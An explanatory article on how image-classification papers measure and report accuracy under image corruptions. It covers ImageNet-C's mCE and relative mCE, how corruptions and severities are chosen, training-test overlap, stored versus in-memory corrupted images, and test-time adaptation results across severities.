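# Reporting accuracy under image corruptions: severity levels, per-corruption tables and selective results

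## What corruption accuracy measures and how papers report it

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image-recognition model to keep naming the object in a picture correctly after something has degraded the picture, such as sensor noise, a lens out of focus, snow or heavy file compression. Researchers measure it by taking a standard set of test images, applying such degradations with a program, and counting the model's mistakes. Each degradation of this kind is a corruption. Nobody designs a corruption to fool one particular model, and in this it differs from an adversarial example, which an attacker computes against a model in order to get the worst result. Corruption accuracy is an average over conditions that a camera might plausibly meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined this average in a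 form equivalent to

$$R(f)=\sum_{c\in C}p(c)\,\Pr\left[f(c(x))=y\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* an image with the correct label *y*, *c* a corruption from some set *C*, and *p(c)* the relative frequency of that corruption in the real world. The value depends on which corruptions are included in *C* and how strong each one is, and the formula specifies neither.

### The ImageNet-C grid

The benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built, ImageNet-C, fixes both. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to those images, in four families:

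- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- **Blur:** defocus blur, glass blur (the view through frosted glass), motion blur and zoom blur.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or contracts small regions of the picture), pixelation and JPEG compression.

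Each corruption has five preset severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The mildest levels barely change an image, while the strongest can leave little of the object visible. Each pairing of one of the 15 corruptions with a severity level is called a cell, so there are 75 cells. Evaluating a model on the 50,000 images in each cell takes 3.75 million predictions and gives 75 error rates, one per cell.

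The corrupted images are distributed as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has a little JPEG compression.

### From 75 error rates to one score

The starting point is the clean error, the share of uncorrupted test images that the model gets wrong. The 75 corrupted error rates are harder to summarise, because fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by dividing by the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let $e_f(c,s)$ be the error of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and $e_A(c,s)$ the error of AlexNet on the same images. The corruption error (CE) is then

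$$CE_f(c)=\frac{e_f(c,1)+e_f(c,2)+\dots+e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1)+e_A(c,2)+\dots+e_A(c,5)}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$mCE_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE_f(c)$$

Papers usually print both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any other reference would do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that reference, the mCE is the plain average error rate, so papers can use "mCE" for two quite different numbers.

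A model can get a good mCE simply by being good at clean images. The relative mCE tries to remove this effect by counting only the rise in error over clean error:

$$\text{Relative }CE_f(c)=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(e_f(c,s)-e_f(\text{clean})\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(e_A(c,s)-e_A(\text{clean})\right)}$$

The relative mCE is again the average over corruptions. (The 2019 text prints this formula without the inner brackets, and a reader could take it to mean that one subtracts the clean error once instead of five times. The published values settle the matter. For the network ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, arithmetic from those values gives 104 with the brackets and 83 without, and the published figure is 104.)

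In the 2019 results, for example, ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7, with CEs ranging from 57 on brightness to 89 on glass blur. Many later papers build on this 50-layer convolutional network. The table below lists its CEs beside AlexNet's mean error on each corruption, which Hendrycks and Dietterich give in an appendix. The last column multiplies AlexNet's error by the CE to recover ResNet-50's error to within about a percentage point.

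| Corruption | AlexNet mean error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE | ResNet-50 mean error (%, arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 | 64 |
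| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 | 54 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 | 61 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 | 47 |

ResNet-50's CE of 57 on brightness means that its error rate is 57% of AlexNet's. It gets about 32% of those images wrong, while AlexNet gets 56.5% wrong. ResNet-50 errs about equally often on fog and elastic transformation, but its CEs are 66 and 85 because AlexNet has a much higher error rate on fog. ResNet-50's highest CE is on glass blur, although its highest raw error is on impulse noise. Over all 15 corruptions, its mean CE is 76.7 and its average error is about 61%, which works out to an accuracy of 39%.

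ResNet-50 does worse on the relative scores. On elastic transformation, its error rises about 31 points above its clean error, while AlexNet's rises 21, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 146. Its relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, although its mCE is almost a quarter lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. Some of the gap in relative mCE may also come from AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%, which leaves its error less room to rise. Both scores can also improve when clean accuracy is lower. DenseNet-121, another network in the 2019 comparison, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

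The grouping of corruptions into families is also a convention. *Larger is not Better*, a 2023 survey of methods for corruption robustness by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, classifies brightness as a digital corruption instead of a weather one. With the 2019 grouping, ResNet-50's CEs average 69.0 for weather and 77.5 for digital. Moving brightness to digital changes the averages to 73.0 and 73.4 (calculated from the table), so the model's apparent strength in bad weather nearly disappears.

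### The 2019 protocol

Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a general dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". One of their failed experiments illustrates the risk. When they put a denoising filter in front of ResNet-50, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They report that the filter helped with noise but also smoothed fine detail out of images with other corruptions, which outweighed the gain on noise. A paper that tested only noise could have presented the same filter as an improvement.

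Under the benchmark's rules, researchers may train on the ImageNet training set and any other training data, but they should not train on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Anyone who does should say so clearly. Researchers may also use other distortions, such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring. For tuning, the benchmark provides four held-out corruptions, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. These let researchers tune a model without fitting it directly to the 15 test corruptions, which would lead them to overestimate its robustness.

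The rules don't settle which training augmentations are too similar to the test corruptions. Uniform noise is closely related to Gaussian noise, and many standard training recipes change an image's contrast or brightness. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), which reports an mCE of 64.9 for its best ResNet-50 variant with data augmentation, left contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes out of training because they overlap with the test corruptions. NoisyStudent, a method in which one network labels millions of images to train the next, had the best mCE in the 2023 survey, at 28.3. Wang and colleagues considered a direct comparison with the other methods unfair because NoisyStudent's training augmentations partly overlapped with ImageNet-C.

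### How practice turned out

Two years after the benchmark, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic count of reported metrics in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They searched a literature database for papers from January 2012 to July 2021 and kept 53 studies of robustness to natural image corruptions. Of the 38 on image classification, 28 reported plain accuracy, 7 reported the mCE, 2 used the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, and 1 used top-1 precision. These counts overstate how often researchers ignored the mCE, because the metric dates from 2019 and the oldest studies from 2013. Plain accuracy needs no reference model, but a reader cannot convert an average accuracy into an mCE without the error on each corruption.

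The review found that 18 studies added corruptions to the training data, and in 10 of those the training corruptions appeared to match the ones in the test. Drenkow and colleagues judged this unlikely to be a fair test of how a model copes with rare conditions. Coverage was also narrow, with 25 studies concentrating on sensor faults such as noise and blur.

In their review, Drenkow and colleagues print the mCE as a sum of 75 ratios, one for each corruption and severity, whereas the 2019 definition sums the errors over the five severities before dividing. Taken literally, the printed formula gives AlexNet, the reference model, a score of 75 instead of 1. Dividing by 75 corrects the scale, but the result can still differ from the 2019 score. In an invented example with two severities, a model errs on 10% and 80% of images and the reference errs on 40% and 80%. The 2019 definition gives 90/120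 = 0.75, while the average of the ratios is (0.25 + 1)/2, or about 0.63.

Wang and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in 2023 among papers that aimed to improve corruption robustness. Many methods had results on only some of the available benchmarks, and papers used different reference models for the mCE or reported only error rates. The survey's table of published ImageNet-C results has 27 rows, of which 21 have an mCE that uses AlexNet as the reference, three have an mCE whose reference is marked as not disclosed, and three have no mCE. The table is therefore better evidence of missing information than of papers using different references. Wang and colleagues preferred to compare plain error rates because they are absolute values, but only 12 of the 27 rows have an error rate on ImageNet-C.

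The survey's own measurements use the smaller ResNet-18 as the reference and give ResNet-50 an mCE of 91.17 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 in 2019. The change of reference accounts for nearly all of this increase, so the higher score doesn't show that the network got worse. Dividing ResNet-50's 2019 CEs by ResNet-18's and averaging the results gives 90.8 (calculated from rounded entries).

No later review seems to have repeated these counts. A few recent papers can't replace one, but they show that the habits persist, including inconsistent use of the name "mCE". *MoireDB* (2025), which introduces a dataset of computer-generated patterns, describes mCE as a plain average over the 15 corruptions, with no reference model. By that definition, the ResNet-50 of 2019 would score about 61. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses "mCE" for both the score on a single benchmark and the average over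 four of them. Two benchmarks for specialized tasks keep the 2019 ratio but change the corruptions and the reference model. *From Code to Field* (2025), on mango leaf diseases, averages over 19 corruptions and divides by the errors of ResNet-101, while *uTHCD-C* (2026), on handwritten Tamil characters, averages over ten and divides by the errors of VGG16-BN. Both papers disclose their choice of reference model, and AlexNet would be an odd one for Tamil handwriting, but an mCE of 70 on one benchmark can't be compared with an mCE of 70 on the other.

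Papers also differ in which corruptions and severity levels they include. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions, the standard 15 plus the four that the 2019 protocol set aside for tuning. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies methods that adjust a model using the unlabelled test images, uses only severity 5 and cites earlier work as the reason. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes severity 5 on the grounds that the object is often no longer visible. It uses only Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4, the two corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across backbones (the network architectures under test). This selection does less harm than it would in a claim of improved robustness, because *SwordBench* is about steering a model's internal representations.

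Sometimes a single paper tests different corruptions on different datasets. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), the main experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, cover all 15 corruptions. On the related CIFAR-100, the "RobAcc" column reports accuracy under Gaussian noise only. The text states this, but a reader who goes straight to the results would probably miss it.

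*BIRD* (2025) reverses the usual protocol by training its teacher models on the 15 standard corruptions and testing the student models that learn from them on the four extra ones. It discloses this, as the 2019 rules asked. The design is a reasonable test of transfer to new corruptions, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary ImageNet-C score. (The printed list of 15 includes brightness twice and omits elastic transformation, presumably by mistake.) Benchmarks derived from ImageNet-C are also difficult to compare because they often differ in construction as well as in the degradations they contain, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out.

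Anyone who reports a gain in corruption accuracy, or has to judge one, faces these choices:

1. Which corruptions to test, which to keep for tuning, and which to allow in training.
2. Which severity levels to run, and whether to print the result for each.
3. Which models to use: the reference model in the mCE, the comparison model without the new method, and the backbones and checkpoints (particular sets of trained weights) on which to try the method.
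4. Which average to take over the cells, and whether to take one at all.
5. How to set out the results for each corruption in a table.
6. Which of the finished results to publish, once it is plain which of them favour the method.
7. How much of all this to write down, so that another group can compare its own numbers.

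## Choosing which corruptions to test

A researcher can test all 15 standard corruptions, one family such as noise, a subset relevant to one use of the model, or a newer benchmark. Each option supports a different claim.

The full set of ImageNet-C corruptions allows comparison with the largest body of earlier results. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better scores on ImageNet-C should indicate general gains in robustness, because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. Later experiments with corruptions outside the set have weakened this claim.

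Testing a single family of corruptions takes less computation, but the result applies only to that family. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with mild Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy on speckle, shot and impulse noise rose from 58% to 88%, but its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on contrast and from 90.4% to 71.5% on fog. Testing only on noise would have missed these losses, as with the denoising filter from 2019.

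Testing a subset of the corruptions suits a claim about one deployment. The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its frequency in the real world, while the usual average weights all 15 equally. For a camera on a ship, fog and motion blur matter and frosted glass probably doesn't, so a shorter list with estimated frequencies would come closer to the definition. ImageNet-C also lacks some obvious conditions, such as rain, which a researcher would have to add. However, few other papers will have results on the same list. The researcher should also choose the list before seeing any results, since the choice of subset can reverse the ranking of two methods.

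### Why equal weights favour some methods

Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise and four are types of blur, so an improvement on noise counts three times in the mCE. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a method lowers the CE by 20 points on each noise corruption and changes nothing else. The mCE falls by 3 × 20/15 = 4 points. If the benchmark had only one noise corruption, and therefore 13 corruptions in all, the mCE would fall by about 1.5 points.

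*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) checked for this by computing the mCE with and without the noise corruptions. It used 12 of the 15 corruptions and set the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 100. Training the network on Gaussian noise lowered the mCE to 89.8, but only to 99.1 without the three noise corruptions. Noise accounts for about 93% of the gain (calculated from the paper's CEs). The paper's own method, which adds noise to a random square patch of each training image, scored 87.2 with the noise corruptions and 96.9 without them.

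Shot noise and Gaussian noise look alike, but appearance is a poor guide to which corruptions duplicate each other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a measurement. They train three copies of a network: a standard one on clean images, *m1* with corruption *c1* added to half of its training images, and *m2* with corruption *c2* added in the same way. For each model they compute a robustness score *R*, the accuracy on a corruption divided by the clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

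$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{std}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{std}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{std}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{std}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested corruption. In an invented example, the standard model has a robustness score of 0.50 on both corruptions. Training on *c1* raises the score to 0.85 on *c1* and 0.80 on *c2*, while training on *c2* raises it to 0.90 on *c2* and 0.78 on *c1*. The fractions are 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.28/0.35 = 0.80, so the overlapping score is about 0.78. A score of 0 means training on one corruption gives no net help with the other, and identical corruptions score 1.

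Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures, which gave very similar results. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly. They then compared the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) with the other seven, using four published ResNet-50 models. SIN+IN trains on both ordinary images and images repainted in other textures. AugMix blends several simple transformations of an image, ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make difficult, and DeepAugment distorts images through a network's internal representation. The table gives mean CEs, where lower is better.

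| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods gained more on the eight overlapping corruptions. ANT improved by 21 points on those but only 5 on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's imbalance, since its users tune their methods to a score that weights noise and blur heavily. The numbers fit that explanation, although noise and blur may also be easier to train against.

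The last two columns are for border, which paints over the edge of the picture, and obstruction, which covers a random square. Neither overlaps with any of the 15 corruptions. Three of the four "robust" models did worse than the standard network on both. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. This would stop noise from counting three times, but weighting the remaining corruptions equally would still be a judgement about what matters.

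*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, is an early example of choosing corruptions by explicit criteria. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 candidates and kept 15. Each had to lower the accuracy of several models, leave the digit readable to a person and be something a model could plausibly encounter. To keep the set broad, they also avoided groups of corruptions on which models performed very similarly. The final list has two noise corruptions and two blurs.

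The choice of corruptions can affect whether a method appears to help or hurt. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attacker, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 80.9%. On MNIST-C, however, adversarially trained models made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary model. The datasets also differ, so the choice of corruptions is only part of the explanation. One of the adversarially trained MNIST models is known to rely on the digits being almost purely black and white, a method that doesn't work on colour photographs.

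### Training images that resemble the test

The 2019 rules discourage training on the test corruptions, but it is easy to do so by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used AutoAugment, a published set of image transformations. They didn't know during training that its CIFAR-10 version changes brightness and contrast, both test corruptions. They warned that their results should not be compared directly with those in other papers. They could still compare two of their own models, with mCEs of 61.2 and 52.0, because both used the same augmentation. Lopes and colleagues removed the contrast and colour operations from AutoAugment before using it, and cautioned that some of the remaining operations might be related to the test corruptions.

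Training on the test corruptions substantially raises accuracy on them. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned a network on all 31 of their candidate corruptions, its average accuracy on them rose from 90.4% to 98.0%. When they left the test corruption out of fine-tuning, the average was only 91.7%.

Removing exact matches isn't enough, however. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with transformed copies of themselves. None of the training images had motion blur, but the networks trained with shifted, sheared or rotated copies did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look much like a blurred one. Changing the colours of the copies brought no such gain.

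To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a trained network as a feature space. They describe a transformation *t* by the average change *f(t)* that it causes in those features over a sample of images. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{MSD}=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

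where *A* is a large sample of transformations from the scheme (100,000 in their experiments) and the second term averages over random versions of the corruption. They chose the minimum because a few similar training images are enough. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions but low for brightness, so the distance measure doesn't detect every kind of overlap.

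### Newer and less familiar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar (written as ImageNet-C with a bar over the C), a benchmark of corruptions unlike the standard ones. They started with 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space, including checkerboards, sparkles, plasma noise and the rippling light under water. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on both benchmarks, and they fixed the selection before seeing how the augmentation methods performed.

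The table gives their error rates for ResNet-50 in per cent. The last two columns show the gain over the baseline, calculated from the error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
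| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method had a higher error on the new corruptions, by 0.7 points for AutoAugment and up to 7.3 for Patch Gaussian and the combination in the last row. Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. (The last three rows use published models with different training settings, so their gains may not come from augmentation alone.) The results also depend on which corruptions the new set includes. Without two of the ten, blue-noise speckles and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3 and 57.2, hardly better than the baseline's 57.4.

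NoisyStudent, which Wang and colleagues singled out for overlap with ImageNet-C, is a less clear case. Mintun and colleagues tested a small version and found almost equal errors on the two benchmarks, 52.1% and 52.2%. They counted it among the models that don't depend mainly on augmentation and show no consistent loss. But the same architecture's error without NoisyStudent fell from 55.7% to 53.4%, so the method's advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 1.2. That would be expected if part of the gain came from overlap, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

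Other benchmarks aim for realism. ImageNet-3DCC, which Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, uses the scene's three-dimensional layout when adding corruptions such as fog or defocus. Its 12 corruptions include low-light noise, camera flash and video compression, but fog is the only weather effect, so the benchmark suits claims about cameras better than claims about weather. Even realistic corruptions are simulations, and two studies from 2020 reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a gain carries over when the synthetic and real corruptions look alike, and probably doesn't otherwise.

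More recently, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen blur, noise and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity. They easily found pictures resembling all four families of ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a public web collection. They also found that the scores of recent models had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Finally, they compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C.

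LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five strengths. They rebuild a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, shift and discolour strips of it, redraw it in bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or vary its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Across nine models trained on web data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. The distorted images remain recognisable in principle, since fine-tuning one large model on the six distortions raised its accuracy from 57% to 88% (averaged from the published results).

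Accuracy is the weakest evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to web-scale models. Li and colleagues set the highest strengths so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, so low scores may show only that LAION-C is hard. The feature distances are more direct evidence, but they depend on the network that supplies the features. Still, the example images alone make it unsafe to call ImageNet-C corruptions "unseen" for a web-scale model. A good score on fog is useful to someone who needs a model for foggy roads, whether or not the training data included fog, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle corruptions absent from its training data. LAION-C is a better test of that, although ordinary cameras don't produce corruptions such as its mosaics.

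### Stored and in-memory versions

Two papers can list the same corruptions and still test different images. Some researchers use the released ImageNet-C files, which have added JPEG compression. Others apply the corruptions "in memory", which means they run the corruption code on the validation images and pass the results straight to the model without that compression.

Ford and colleagues found that an Inception v3 network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on severity 5 Gaussian noise applied in memory, but only 10% accurate on the stored files, even though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, for the ordinary network and the one trained on noise. The stored-file averages for fog and contrast are calculated from the published results at each severity, and the changes are calculated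 before rounding.

| Corruption | In memory: ordinary → noise-trained | Change | Stored: ordinary → noise-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 → 67.5 | +27.2 | 36.6 → 40.3 | +3.7 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 → 67.5 | +28.8 | 34.3 → 38.8 | +4.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 → 66.4 | +28.4 | 34.7 → 37.7 | +3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 → 43.4 | +3.1 | 31.1 → 32.9 | +1.8 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 → 39.4 | +13.0 | 19.3 → 29.8 | +10.5 |
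| Zoom blur | 31.6 → 33.0 | +1.4 | 30.1 → 33.1 | +3.0 |
| Fog | 60.0 → 54.0 | −6.0 | 52.4 → 52.3 | −0.1 |
| Contrast | 45.2 → 39.0 | −6.2 | 35.9 → 35.8 | −0.2 |

On the stored files, most of the gain on noise and nearly all of the loss on fog and contrast disappear. At severities 1 to 3, noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast by 1.7 to 6.3 points in memory but raises it by 0.1 to 1.7 points on the stored files. The overall gain was 7.6 points in memory and 3.9 on the stored files, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because software problems kept Ford and colleagues from running motion blur, snow and frost in memory.

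Lopes and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNet-50. Training on Gaussian noise lowered the error on shot noise by 37.5% in memory and by about 6% on the stored files (calculated from their CEs). Their mCE fell from 100 to 89.8 in memory and from 75.3 to 73.9 on the stored files. These two mCE gains are based on different reference models and different lists of corruptions. The in-memory list lacks glass blur, motion blur and snow.

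Results on the stored files are comparable with the 2019 scores. Compressing an image after adding noise is also realistic, because a camera that saves JPEGs does the same with sensor noise. The in-memory version isolates the named corruption. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate test sets, so its 38 "corruption types" are 20 distinct corruptions, 18 of which appear in both versions.

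CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files are uncompressed arrays, but papers differ in which of its corruptions they include. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruptions, while Mintun and colleagues use 15. Ford and colleagues also average over 15, but they include speckle noise and Gaussian blur and leave out Gaussian noise and frost. Readers therefore can't tell from the number 15 alone which corruptions an average covers.

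## Choosing severity levels and reporting each one

After choosing a list of corruptions, a researcher still has to decide how strong to make them and which strengths to report. Suppose two models have the following error rates on one corruption (the numbers are invented).

| Severity | Model A error (%) | Model B error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 15 | 28 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 |
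| 5 | 65 | 34 |
| Average of all five | 30 | 30 |
| Average without severity 5 | 21.25 | 29 |

Both models have an average error of 30% over the five severity levels. They also have the same corruption error, because their errors over those levels have the same sum. But Model A fails almost twice as often as Model B at severity 5, and Model B fails 2.6 times as often as Model A at severity 1. A paper that reported only severity 5 would therefore put Model B ahead by 31 points, while one that left out severity 5 would put Model A ahead by almost 8.

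The average over all five levels weights them equally, but strong corruption causes most of the errors. Severity 5 accounts for 65 of Model A's 150 error points, and severity 1 for only 10. Removing a tenth of the errors at severity 5 lowers the average by 1.3 points, while removing a tenth at severity 1 lowers it by 0.2. The mCE therefore favors improvements under strong corruption, which may or may not match the conditions in which a camera is used.

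### Test-time adaptation across all 75 cells

Severity matters a great deal in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on the unlabelled test images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared three such methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each. The starting model was WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its batch-normalization layers rescale the network's internal signals using a mean and a variance that normally come from the training images. These values fit poorly when degraded images shift the signals.

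The simplest of the three methods, BN-Adapt, recomputes the mean and variance from each batch of 200 test images and changes nothing else. TENT does the same, but also takes one training step per batch on the layers' scale and shift parameters. The step lowers the average entropy of the predictions:

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k\mid x_i)\log p(k\mid x_i)$$

Here *B* is the number of images in the batch, *K* the number of classes, and *p(k|x)* the probability that the model assigns to class *k*. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class, so TENT makes the model more confident without any information about whether its predictions are correct. EATA, which Guha Majumdar and Saha reimplemented, uses only images that pass a confidence filter and a novelty filter, and it penalises large changes to the parameters. Each method started from a fresh copy of the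 model in every cell.

The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over the 15 corruptions. The last two columns are calculated from these accuracies and compare TENT with no adaptation.

| Severity | No adaptation | BN-Adapt | TENT | EATA | Gain from TENT (points) | Errors removed by TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 90.41 | 3.97 | 30% |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 88.39 | 7.78 | 42% |
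| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 86.55 | 12.63 | 50% |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 83.48 | 17.15 | 53% |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 79.69 | 24.93 | 57% |

TENT's gain at severity 5 is more than six times its gain at severity 1, and almost twice its average gain of 13.29 points. Much of this growth occurs because the model makes more errors at severity 5, so there are more to remove. As a share of the model's errors, the gain slightly less than doubles from severity 1 to severity 5.

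Even a table with one row per severity doesn't show which corruptions adaptation makes worse. Of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, TENT lowered accuracy in 6, and BN-Adapt and EATA each lowered it in 7. All three methods lost accuracy on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1, and BN-Adapt and EATA also lost accuracy on fog at severity 2. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate in all of these cases. On brightness at severity 1, TENT lost 1.14 points, or 114 more mistakes in 10,000 images, compared with 0.79 points for BN-Adapt and 0.89 for EATA. These losses are small compared with the gains on strong noise, but at severity 1 they affect 4 of the 15 corruptions, while the table above shows only an average gain of 3.97 points at that severity.

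Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that the entropy step has little to correct when the predictions are already right, and can overshoot. They did not record the model's confidence on individual images, so this is a conjecture. It also can't be the whole explanation, because BN-Adapt has no entropy step and loses accuracy in the same cells. Another possible cause is that 200 images give a rougher estimate of the mean and variance than the full training set, which would lower accuracy wherever there is little shift to correct. The batch-size experiments are consistent with this. On six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, BN-Adapt's average accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 images to 83.62% with batches of 512.

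The study also describes EATA as nearly "inactive". Its accuracy differed from BN-Adapt's by an average of only 0.09 points, and from TENT's by 1.08 points. At severity 5, EATA gained 23.2 points over the unadapted model, but its filtered training steps appear to have contributed little, because BN-Adapt gained 23.1 points with no training steps.

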